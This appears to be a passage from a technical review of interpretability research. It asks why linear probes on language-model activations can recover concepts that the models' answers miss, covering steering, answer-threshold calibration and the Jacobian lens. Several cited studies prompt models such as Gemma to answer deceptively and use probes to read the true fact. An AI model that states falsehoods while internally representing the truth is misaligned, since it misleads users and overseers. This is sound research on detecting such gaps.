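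This helps separate correlated concepts. Many words belong to only one grammatical category, so a probe for the category might be recognising words instead. Suppose UV is 0.60 with all features, stays at 0.60 without the categories, and rises to 0.75 without the words. The categories then add nothing beyond what the words supply, however well an ordinary probe can recover the categories. In the models that Shen and colleagues tested, grammar and vocabulary each contributed something the other did not.

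As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, the encoding probe is observational, so it can't show what a model uses. A concept that explains very little of the variance might still determine an answer, since the answer margin depends on a single direction, u. The two models in the study, wav2vec2 and BERT, also don't answer prompts the way a chatbot does, so the method has so far provided little evidence about a gap between probes and prompts.

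### Separating what a probe reads from what drives the answer

Tiwari and colleagues split a probe into components to see which ones affect the model's behaviour. They used Gemma 2 9B Instruct and a published probe for whether a statement is true. They prompted the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used the layer 20 activations at the last token.

They split these activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a large dictionary, in this case one of 16,384:

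h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. The probe's score splits in the same way, into terms fᵢ(w·dᵢ). The researchers ranked the features by the size of w·dᵢ, the probe's weight on feature i. They also ranked them separately by how much a small change in fᵢ would alter the model's True–False margin.

The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though this was more than the roughly 2 expected by chance. The researchers then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activation. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the model's answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much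 as removing the shared ones. The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case.

This is the most direct evidence that a probe can give weight to features that have little effect on the answer. However, the comparison favours the shared features, because the researchers selected them for their influence on the margin, which also determines whether an answer flips. When they ranked the features on one half of the statements and measured flips on the other, the flip rates were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

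Tiwari and colleagues also report a result that counts against this view. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing to the probe's score when it is inactive, so they also picked 16 features by their actual contribution to the score, without using the model's margin. Removing these flipped 17.6% of answers, more than removing the 16 shared features did. The features that contribute most to this probe's score therefore do affect what Gemma answers. The study does rule out inspecting the probe's weights as a way to find the features a model uses.

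In *When Decodability Is Not Enough*, Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026) likewise ask whether a direction that a probe can decode for logical validity also drives what the model does. Klein cites their study as one of several showing that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what the model uses.

*Representation Without Control* (2026) tested a Gemma model on the realization effect, people's tendency to take different risks after a loss on paper than after one they have locked in. A linear readout could recover the relevant condition, but steering failed to control the model's numerical answers. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) argues more generally that representations become readable before they become causal. Its experiments cover six model sizes and four families of answer formats. The effects of steering stayed flat as the steering got stronger, so weak steering is unlikely to explain the gap.

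Both failures are weaker evidence for this view than they seem. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) lists untested reasons why steering along a probe's direction might fail even if the model uses the concept. The model may spread the concept over many directions or encode it nonlinearly, the probe may have found only part of what matters, or steering may produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. The paper's own steering experiment failed a check on its apparatus, and it draws no causal conclusion either way. *Lagged Coupling* limits its claims to edits at a single site and leaves open whether interventions at several sites would work.

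### Probes that pass stricter tests

Some gaps remain under stricter tests. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on logic problems with some structures and tested it on problems with others, using a 4-billion-parameter model. The model answered 82 of the test problems incorrectly, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of those (63.4%), where guessing would get about 41. The advantage is modest, but it can't come from training the probe on problems with the same structure.

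Overall, the probe scored 95.0% and the model 93.2%, which implies that the probe got about 30 problems wrong that the model got right. For this model, the probe and the prompt do almost equally well and fail on partly different problems, so it would be misleading to say that the probe reads out what the model "really" concluded.

The same researchers tested a smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on mazes that take two or three steps. A probe scored 0.704 and the model's answer margin 0.587, while a baseline given only the proposed answer scored 0.500, which is chance. Villuri and colleagues add that their procedure yields no gap when the model shows no detectable sign of having worked out the answer. In Choo and colleagues' study of user requests, the probe also continued to outperform a word counter when the wording was misleading.

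Shifting a model's activations along some probe directions also changes what the model says. Li and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a method called inference-time intervention. They trained a probe for truthfulness on the output of each attention head, selected the heads with the most accurate probes, and shifted those heads' outputs in the truthful direction while the model wrote its answer. The model then gave more truthful answers to questions that often elicit common misconceptions. If the probes had found only information the model didn't use, the shift shouldn't have helped.

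*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) found something similar for moral concepts in OLMo-2 7B. Adding the direction for one kind of moral concern moved the model's text towards that concern, and adding more of it moved the text further. Deleting the direction harmed continuations about that concern more than those about other concerns. The paper calls these checks preliminary because it didn't compare the effects with those of random directions.

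Probes can also miss something that the model uses. Millière describes a probe's result as an upper bound on what the model could use, but that holds only if the probe can detect every format in which the model might hold the concept. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In that study, function vectors changed the output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where two lenses and a two-layer probe all failed to decode the answer.

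### What successful steering leaves open

Even if steering along a probe's direction changes the model's answers, the direction might just push the model towards one answer word. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example using a version of Gemma instructed to answer untruthfully about a fact that is either 0 or 1. A probe could recover the fact perfectly. Steering along its direction moved the rate of truthful answers between about 37% and 52% when the fact was 1, but left it at zero when the fact was 0. If the model used the direction to represent the fact, steering should have an effect in both cases. The paper notes that adding the same push on every trial can't distinguish a bias towards one answer from use of the fact.

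The same doubt applies to the result from Tiwari and colleagues. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy did not improve. This consistency is a sign of causal control over the output, as they say, but the features could control the word "True" rather than the model's representation of whether the statement is true. To distinguish the two, a researcher can choose the sign of the push for each statement and check that true and false statements both respond as predicted.

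Steering a model along a direction also doesn't establish which concept the direction represents. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, found that models represent whether an argument is valid and whether it is plausible along closely aligned directions. Steering with the plausibility direction changes the models' judgements of validity, and steering with the validity direction changes their judgements of plausibility. Someone who tested only the plausibility direction on questions about validity could mistake it for a validity direction.

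An intervention can change one part of a model's output but have little effect on a later part. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* reports an exploratory experiment that swapped whole activation vectors between runs while a model was reasoning step by step. The swaps often changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but had little effect on its final answer.

### When a gap counts as evidence about the model

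A researcher who wants to show that a model encodes a concept it fails to state should first train a text-only classifier on the same labels as the probe. The probe's lead over that classifier measures what the activations add better than its lead over the prompt does. In the study by Choo and colleagues, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B beats the prompt by 26 points and a word counter by 11. In the sermon study, the probe has no such lead, because distance alone beats it.

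The probe should also show high selectivity on a control task. It should remain more accurate than the model's own answers on items that differ in structure from its training set, and on items where the concept and its most likely cues would give different labels. These tests should use the same prompt as the model's answers, because a probe's direction can vary with the prompt. If the probe passes them, that is good evidence that the concept, or something very close to it, is in the activations.

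Showing that the model uses the concept also requires an intervention. The intervention should have a larger effect than changes of the same size in random directions, because any large enough change can disturb an answer. It should also be able to move answers both ways, and it should affect neighbouring concepts less. Items that the model answers correctly are a better test of whether the probe's direction normally contributes to the answer than the items that create the gap. On those items, the model by definition does not give the answer that the probe recovers, so deleting the direction may well change little.

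Even if a well-run intervention has no effect on the model's answer, that wouldn't establish that the model doesn't use the information. The concept might influence other behaviour, such as the model's choice of a next step in a longer task. To find out, researchers would have to search for other behaviour that changes when they edit the same direction. None of the failed steering experiments described here included such a search.

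## The view that the concept is lost at the answer itself

On this view, the scores from which the model picks its answer still encode the concept, and the model loses the concept only when it chooses a word. The main evidence is Villuri and colleagues' study of Qwen3-0.6B, an open 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

### A model that always answers YES

The researchers gave the model some premises and a candidate conclusion, asked whether the conclusion follows, and told it to reply with one word, YES or NO. They used 30 logical structures, each a proof of 8 to 16 steps, in 20 versions on different topics. They paired each of the resulting 600 sets of premises once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a conclusion that doesn't follow, for a total of 1,200 checks.

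A foil differs from the true conclusion by one change in meaning. Most foils (527) turn an affirmative statement into a negative one or the reverse. Another 46 name the wrong thing from the premises, and 27 swap two parts of the sentence, so that, for example, "the application builds and the module passes" becomes "the module builds and the application passes". A language model wrote these foils, which might have given them a recognisable style, so the researchers also generated 503 more by fixed rules.

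Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 checks, so its accuracy on them was exactly 50%. It also answered YES to all 503 extra foils. A probe on its activations reached an AUC of 0.964. Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on 29 structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this until they had tested every structure. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

Some of the probe's success comes from how plausible a conclusion sounds on its own. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817. On foils that swap roles within a sentence, however, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and only 0.592 without them, so for those foils, at least, it was detecting something about the logic.

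The model's own answer margin (YES minus NO) had an AUC of 0.887 with no training, so most of what the probe detected was already in the model's output. Only the probe was tested without premises, so it is unclear how much of the 0.887 reflects plausibility.

### Why only the sign of the margin matters

In a forced-choice setting, the model can answer only YES or NO. If it always picks the word with the higher logit, it answers YES when the margin (the YES logit minus the NO logit) is above zero and NO when it is below. Margins of 0.1 and 10 produce the same answer, so any information in the size of the margin is lost. The margin itself depends on the final activation along only one direction. Going from activation to margin, and then from margin to answer, can lose information about whether a conclusion is valid, and neither step can add any.

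Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information, and identify them by comparing two AUCs:

| Failure | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What would repair it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miscalibration | High | High | Moving the threshold between YES and NO |
| Misalignment | High | Near 0.5 | Reading the activations directly |
| Absence | Low | Low | Nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

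Qwen3-0.6B mainly has the first problem. The difference of 0.076 between the probe and the margin suggests that it also has the second to a small degree, but training on labels can also give a probe an advantage.

A simple model of the margins shows how a good ranking can produce useless answers. Assume that the margins for valid and invalid conclusions follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d standard deviations apart. Then

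AUC = Φ(d/√2)

best possible accuracy = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The √2 appears because AUC compares two random margins, and the difference between them varies more than either does alone. The best threshold lies halfway between the two means, at a distance of d/2 from each.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers measured a d of 1.72. For that value, the formulas give an AUC of Φ(1.22), or 0.89, and a best accuracy of Φ(0.86), or about 80%. The researchers measured an AUC of 0.887, and an accuracy of 81.0% after moving the threshold.

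The actual threshold, zero, is far from the best one. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so even the average foil would be about 3.7 standard deviations above it (4.6 − 0.86). Only about one foil in 10,000 would get a NO, so the expected result for 600 foils is a YES to every one.

### Moving the threshold

The repair that raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0% uses a single threshold, τ, and counts the model's answer as YES only if the margin exceeds it. Villuri and colleagues fitted τ to 29 structures at a time and tested it on the remaining one. The fitted value was about 2.93, which means YES had to receive more than about 95% of the combined probability of YES and NO.

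The threshold can also be set without labelled examples. Placing it at the median margin, so that half the answers are YES, also gave 81.0%. This requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, and users rarely know the proportion for their own questions.

The researchers then tested five models from three families, varying the prompt across three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for 120 combinations. In 90 of these, the labels were words with a relevant meaning, such as YES and NO. Across these 90, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.93. Beyond about two standard deviations from zero, accuracy was at chance.

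Some correlation of this kind is expected, because a threshold further from the middle gives worse answers whenever the ranking stays the same. The ranking did stay nearly the same, which is the more informative result. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC. Changing the prompt mostly moved the margins up or down together.

Worked examples had a similar effect. With four of them in the prompt, Qwen3-0.6B's average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and its accuracy rose to 81.9%. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples did reorder some problems, since the rank correlation between the margins with and without them was 0.79. When the model instead reasoned at length before answering, its accuracy reached 90.2%, which is higher than any threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the reasoning probably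 added computation.

A threshold fitted to one phrasing doesn't fully carry over to another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two phrasings had similar offsets, and 63% to 75% when their offsets differed by two standard deviations.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and told them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% also moved the threshold towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. The models' ability to rank the texts changed much less, and in no consistent direction.

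Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, separated the two quantities with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements. They asked models whether using a tool makes sense in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Let H be the share of sensible uses that the model accepts and F the share of bad uses that it accepts. Then

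d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

where z is the inverse of Φ. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart, like d above. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant it is to say yes. A model that accepts 84% of sensible uses and 16% of bad ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. One that accepts 50% and 2% has almost the same d′ but a c of about 1. Its accuracy is 74% instead of 84%, purely because of where it draws the line.

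Dong and colleagues found that steering could shift a model's criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. This is causal evidence that the two are separable, which Villuri and colleagues lack because they never intervened on the activations. A more neutral criterion didn't always improve accuracy, though. On a separate benchmark of when to call a tool, steering a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model raised its rate of calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its accuracy by about three points.

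### Label bias in earlier and later models

Researchers knew about shifted thresholds well before they connected them with probes. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 on tasks such as labelling film reviews Positive or Negative. Reordering the examples in a prompt could raise accuracy from 54% to 93%. They traced this to the model's biases towards labels that are frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words that are common in the training text. With one prompt, raising the cut-off for the probability of "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 was enough to give 94% accuracy.

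To estimate the bias without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review with an empty input such as "N/A". GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of about 62%. They then divided each label's probability by the probability it received for the empty input, which raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

This method mostly failed on the logic task. It brought Qwen3-0.6B to only 55.9%, because the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) notes that such estimates can be inaccurate when the input contains several sentences, as a list of premises does. The model's offset evidently depends on having real premises and a real conclusion in the prompt, which makes it harder to correct than a fixed bias toward the word YES.

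Newer models still have label biases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme preferences in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models, some for yes and others for no. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "No" on yes–no questions in all the models it tested. Larger and instruction-tuned models usually had weaker biases.

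A model may prefer YES because it is too ready to accept the claim or because it favours the word itself. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) adds a third possible reason, a preference for whichever option comes first in the prompt. It varied these factors separately in ten frontier models and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer.

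Dong and colleagues separated caution about using the tool from a preference for the word "No" by also asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" meant approval. For four of the 16 models, the preference for "No" explained nearly all of their apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after the researchers corrected for it. Using a different pair of answer words might therefore help some models and do little for others.

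### Asking for a judgement or measuring probabilities

The margin is one of several ways to measure what a model's output contains without relying on its answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares such measurements with prompts on questions about language. To test whether a model has learned verb agreement, a researcher can give it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is" as the next word. Or the researcher can quote the fragment and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method, like the yes–no questions about grammar put to GPT-3, also tests whether the model can report what it has learned.

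Hu and Levy tested six models, from an 80-million-parameter version of Flan-T5 to GPT-3.5. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging whether a sentence is good English, and choosing the better of two sentences. Direct measurement did at least as well as prompting in nearly every case.

A shifted threshold may explain part of this. When the prompts showed one sentence at a time, the answer counted as YES if YES was more probable than NO, so a general preference for one word would lower accuracy. Every model that had scored above chance improved when the prompt showed both sentences and asked which was better.

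A constant preference for YES does not explain another of Hu and Levy's results. For each pair of sentences, they subtracted the log probability of YES for the bad sentence from that for the good one, which largely cancels out such a preference. They then correlated this difference with the difference in probability that the model assigned to the two sentences themselves. Across the four tasks and several kinds of prompt, the correlation weakened as the question moved further from simple next-word prediction. Prompting therefore changed the ranking of the items, not just the threshold for answering YES.

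They suggest that string probabilities reflect a model's competence in a language, while its answers to prompts reflect its performance. This distinction works for grammar because a grammatical sentence should be more probable than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. It is harder to apply to the logic task because no sentence's probability directly measures whether a proof is valid. The nearest equivalent is the margin, which already depends on the model's understanding of the question.

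### Larger models and a task without plausibility cues

Both the miscalibration and the probe's advantage shrink in larger Qwen3 models on the logic task:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
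| Answer the model writes, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

At 4 billion parameters, the threshold is already about right, and fitting a new one adds almost nothing. The probe's lead over the margin falls from 0.076 to 0.010 and then 0.008. The 95% confidence intervals for the last two values just exclude zero, so the probe keeps a small advantage that no choice of threshold could remove.

The 8B model does worse than the 4B model when it writes its answer freely. In 113 of its 1,200 replies, neither YES nor NO appears, and Villuri and colleagues counted these as wrong. Its accuracy on the remaining replies was 93.7%. The concept is still lost at the answer, but it is lost because the model didn't follow the format. Reading the margin avoids this problem, but a user who sees only the text can't read the margin.

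Villuri and colleagues describe the offset as a property that small models acquire in pretraining. The 0.6B model's average margin was already 2.6 standard deviations above zero before instruction training, while the corresponding 4B model was nearly centred. Results from other models suggest that size is less decisive. Dong and colleagues found that two same-sized releases of Mistral-Small-24B fell on opposite sides of the neutral criterion. Laubrock tested models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with a plain prompt, and in 23 of the 36 conditions they gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

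The maze task tests whether the diagnosis holds when the candidate answer contains no clue. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, and the candidate states where the ant ends up. Each false candidate is the true endpoint of another path, so it looks like a true one. On paths of four to six moves, Qwen3-0.6B's margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had 0.581. Both are near the chance level of 0.5, so this case is close to the third failure, absence.

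Miscalibration explains the gap on paths of two or three moves (0.587 for the margin, 0.704 for the probe) less well. If both scores follow the normal model, the best threshold would give about 56% accuracy on the margin and about 65% on the probe. Most of the possible improvement over chance would then require access to the activations. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, by contrast, the margin reached 0.799 on the mazes, and a fitted threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%. How much of a gap comes from the threshold therefore depends on the model and the task.

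### When the ranking is backwards

A fourth possibility, besides the three failures, is a margin whose AUC is well below 0.5. Villuri and colleagues found this when they replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, "B" if the conclusion follows and "A" if it doesn't. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03. The margin ranked the cases almost perfectly in reverse, which suggests that the model attached the letters to the wrong verdicts. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing every answer would have worked, but a user would need labelled examples to know that.

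A similar reversal occurred in Qwen3-0.6B when the researchers negated the question, which made YES the correct answer for a foil. The model still answered mostly YES, but 32 of its 40 NO answers were for foils. Its accuracy was 38%, worse than guessing. It apparently answered whether the conclusion was valid and ignored the negation.

Laubrock presents such reversals as evidence that a shifted threshold is not a general explanation. The models had to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, before any training as assistants, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but both models answered "False" almost every time. The answers alone suggest the same miscalibration as in Qwen3-0.6B.

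The two models differ in their margins. Laubrock converted each AUC into a sensitivity with d′ = √2·z(AUC), which is the earlier formula solved for d. OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.71. Apertus had a d′ of −0.88, an AUC of about 0.27, so it tended to score "True" higher for false statements than for true ones. A different threshold wouldn't fix Apertus, because it wouldn't change the order of the cases.

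The likely cause is that the base models registered whether the city and country belong together but missed the word "not". A probe trained on simple affirmative statements also reversed true and false on the negated ones in both models. Laubrock didn't test whether the models' answers matched the probe's, statement by statement.

A backwards ranking can also come from cues that are misleading for the texts being ranked. In the study of human and AI authorship, several models ranked the texts in reverse, but a probe trained on newspaper articles also ranked short chat messages in reverse. A model that applied what it had learned from news to chats would make the same mistake without misreading its own activations. Classifiers that only counted words also did about as well as the probes in that task, so the probes' success is weak evidence of what the models had inferred.

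### Answers without a single margin

The logic and maze problems are synthetic, and each has two possible answers. Most questions put to a language model have many acceptable answers, so there is no single margin to measure. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, described how acceptable answers can take probability from one another. A model asked what a person should use to submerge himself in water may give most of its probability to "bathtub". If the listed options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" but not "bathtub", the model can choose "puddle", because "bathtub" has taken probability from "whirlpool bath".

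Their correction scores each option by how much the question raises its probability:

score = P(option | question) / P(option | a generic lead-in)

The lead-in might be "the answer is:". A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability both after the question and after the lead-in alone, so its rarity cancels out. This correction raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 33% to 58% on OpenBookQA, which consists of school science questions. It was less accurate than the raw probabilities on a few other datasets.

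*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition can change the choice only when the unlisted phrases together hold more probability than the difference between the top two options. For example, if the top two options have probabilities of 50% and 30% and the unlisted phrases have 15% in total, the second option would reach only 45% even if every unlisted phrase meant the same thing as that option.

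A probe faces another difficulty when the model writes a full answer, because the text may reveal whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which ones were right. For comparison, they trained a classifier on ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it formed a complete sentence. With labels based on matching keywords, the classifier scored 0.870 on new problems and the probe 0.856. When two language models graded the 4B model's answers more carefully, the classifier scored 0.947 under a strict standard and the probe 0.818.

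The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which a reader could see without access to the activations. The keyword labels marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, compared with 5.5% under strict grading. Because these labels partly measured wording, a probe could score well by learning which wordings contained the keywords.

Outputs can match a probe even when they reveal no such errors. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tried to predict which groups of physics problems would expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. A predictor fitted to the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers, scored 0.727. The probe scored 0.033 higher, a difference within the margin of error for 135 groups.

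Open-ended factual questions need separate evidence because a wrong answer to them can be perfectly fluent. For the written conclusions, Villuri and colleagues infer from their audit that the activations may contain more than the text, but that a probe can't establish this when ten features of the answer predict its correctness better than the probe does.

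## The view that the concept is held in a form the output does not read

On this view, a model encodes a concept and may even use it, but in a form that the layers producing the answer don't draw on. This would produce what Villuri and colleagues call misalignment, in which a probe succeeds but the answer margin carries little information. They found only a trace of it in their smallest model's answers to logic problems.

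The most detailed case for the view comes from Anthropic's study of its own Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues separate the representations that a model can put into words from the rest of its activations. They find that the first group is small and that the model's reports depend on it almost entirely. Most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all rely on a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

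### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector δ to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. If δ is small enough, the effect on the final vector at a later position t′ is close to linear:

change in h(final, t′) ≈ J δ

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the final vector with respect to the vector at layer ℓ. J depends on the text. In a question about how many legs spiders have, strengthening the concept "spider" should raise the score of "8", while in a sentence about pests it might raise the score of "bite". To find the effects that hold across contexts, Gurnee and colleagues average J over a thousand texts of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of an earlier and a later position, including pairs where the two are the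 same (t′ = t). This gives one matrix per layer, J_ℓ.

To read an activation h, they multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and apply the unembedding. If we ignore the normalisation, the score of a token with unembedding vector u is

u·(J_ℓh) = (J_ℓᵀu)·h = v·h

Like the relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, this works as a linear probe whose weights come from the model itself. Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, v = J_ℓᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that v is also the direction in which a small step raises the token's average score fastest.

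For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" among its top tokens in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes the lens as meant to find information that the model doesn't output but could if asked.

### How it differs from the logit lens and the tuned lens

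All three lenses turn a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of tokens. They differ in what they do to the activation before applying the unembedding:

| Lens | Activation passed to the unembedding | Where the map comes from | Usual result in the middle layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logit lens | h | No map | Noise at first, then intermediate concepts |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Training to match the model's next-token probabilities | The eventual output |
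| J-lens | J_ℓh | Averaged derivatives | Intermediate concepts |

On one two-step question, the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but only word fragments earlier. The tuned lens gave the answer, "red", from about 38% of the way through the model. Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens's training, which rewards guessing the output as early as possible. In the first third of the model, most of the tuned lens's predictive advantage came from the term b, which is the same for every input.

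They then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The J-lens ranked those concepts highest on all six, though only by a small margin over the logit lens on two of them. On the two-step questions, deleting a concept's J-lens vector changed the model's output about twice as much as deleting the corresponding vector from either of the other lenses. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and the tuned lens is the best choice for finding out what the model will answer.

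A derivative describes only small changes, so Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out when an average of derivatives should be informative about whole activations. They start from a known theorem that if activations follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the averaged Jacobian equals the slope of the least-squares linear prediction of the model's final vectors.

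A one-dimensional example shows why the distribution matters. The function h³ has a slope of 3h². If h follows a standard normal distribution, the average slope is 3, and the best-fitting line also has a slope of 3. If h is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the line through the two points has a slope of 1.

Real activations are not Gaussian and the later layers are not linear, so the J-lens makes both kinds of error. Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink towards the output in Qwen3-8B. This could explain why the J-lens is noisy in roughly the first third of a model. Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether those layers contain nothing the model could verbalise or the lens fails to read them, and the Qwen result favours the second possibility.

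Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. Many of these pairs are neighbouring positions, so the lens largely measures what an activation makes the model likely to say soon. Using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects made the lens better at finding intermediate concepts.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a combination of enough J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. The J-space is the much smaller set of activations that can be produced by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow up to 25 vectors. In a plane with three J-lens vectors and a limit of one vector at a time, the J-space would be three rays from the origin. Most of the plane would lie outside it, even though adding and subtracting multiples of any two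 of the vectors could reach every point.

The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it, which an approximate search algorithm finds. The remainder of the activation is the non-J-space component. The J-space component accounted for at most about 10% of the variance of Sonnet 4.5's activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

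Its contents also change with depth. Between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, the top tokens name abstract concepts that persist from one position to the next. After that, they switch to the next word of the output.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues test whether the model uses what the lens finds by swapping two concepts within an activation h. They find the amounts of v_s, the J-lens vector of the concept that is present, and v_t, the J-lens vector of its replacement, that best account for h. They then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of h unchanged.

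Take a three-dimensional example, with v_s = (1, 0, 0), v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (2, 0.4, 3). The third entry of h has nothing to do with either concept. The first two entries require

a + 0.6b = 2

0.8b = 0.4

so a = 1.7 and b = 0.5. After the exchange, the amount of v_s is 0.5 and the amount of v_t is 1.7, which gives

h′ = 0.5(1, 0, 0) + 1.7(0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.52, 1.36, 3)

The swap also exchanges the lens scores, v·h. The score for v_s falls from 2 to 1.52, and the score for v_t rises from 1.52 to 2. The scores differ from the amounts a and b because the two vectors overlap. Exchanging the scores directly, as if the vectors were at right angles, would count the overlap twice.

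When the researchers replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector as Sonnet 4.5 processed the question about the animal that spins webs, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap probably works through the intermediate step, rather than through some trace of "6" in the "ant" vector, because it took effect at earlier layers than a direct swap of the two answers did.

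The model can also use the same vector to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent that the model gave. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, with 42 of 48 succeeding for countries and 0 of 48 for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was barely present in the J-space.

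### Which part of a concept the model reports from

These swaps show that J-lens vectors affect the output, but another direction encoding the same concept might do so equally well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens. They recorded the activation just before Sonnet 4.5 answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. Using 16 J-lens vectors, they split each concept vector into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

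The model then had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the item it had chosen for another one that was not among its ten likeliest answers, and counted how often the new item reached the top five:

| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five |
| --- | --- |
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
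| The remainder | 5% |

In another run, they held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values in all layers, which they call clamping. The remainder then had no effect. The 5% seen without clamping apparently came from later layers using the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space.

The researchers scaled all three changes to the same size. A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has only about a quarter of its length (the square root of 0.065 is about 0.25), so the scaling made the J-space component considerably larger, relative to the remainder, than it is in an ordinary run. The table therefore shows that J-space directions influence the report far more per unit of length than the remainder does, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

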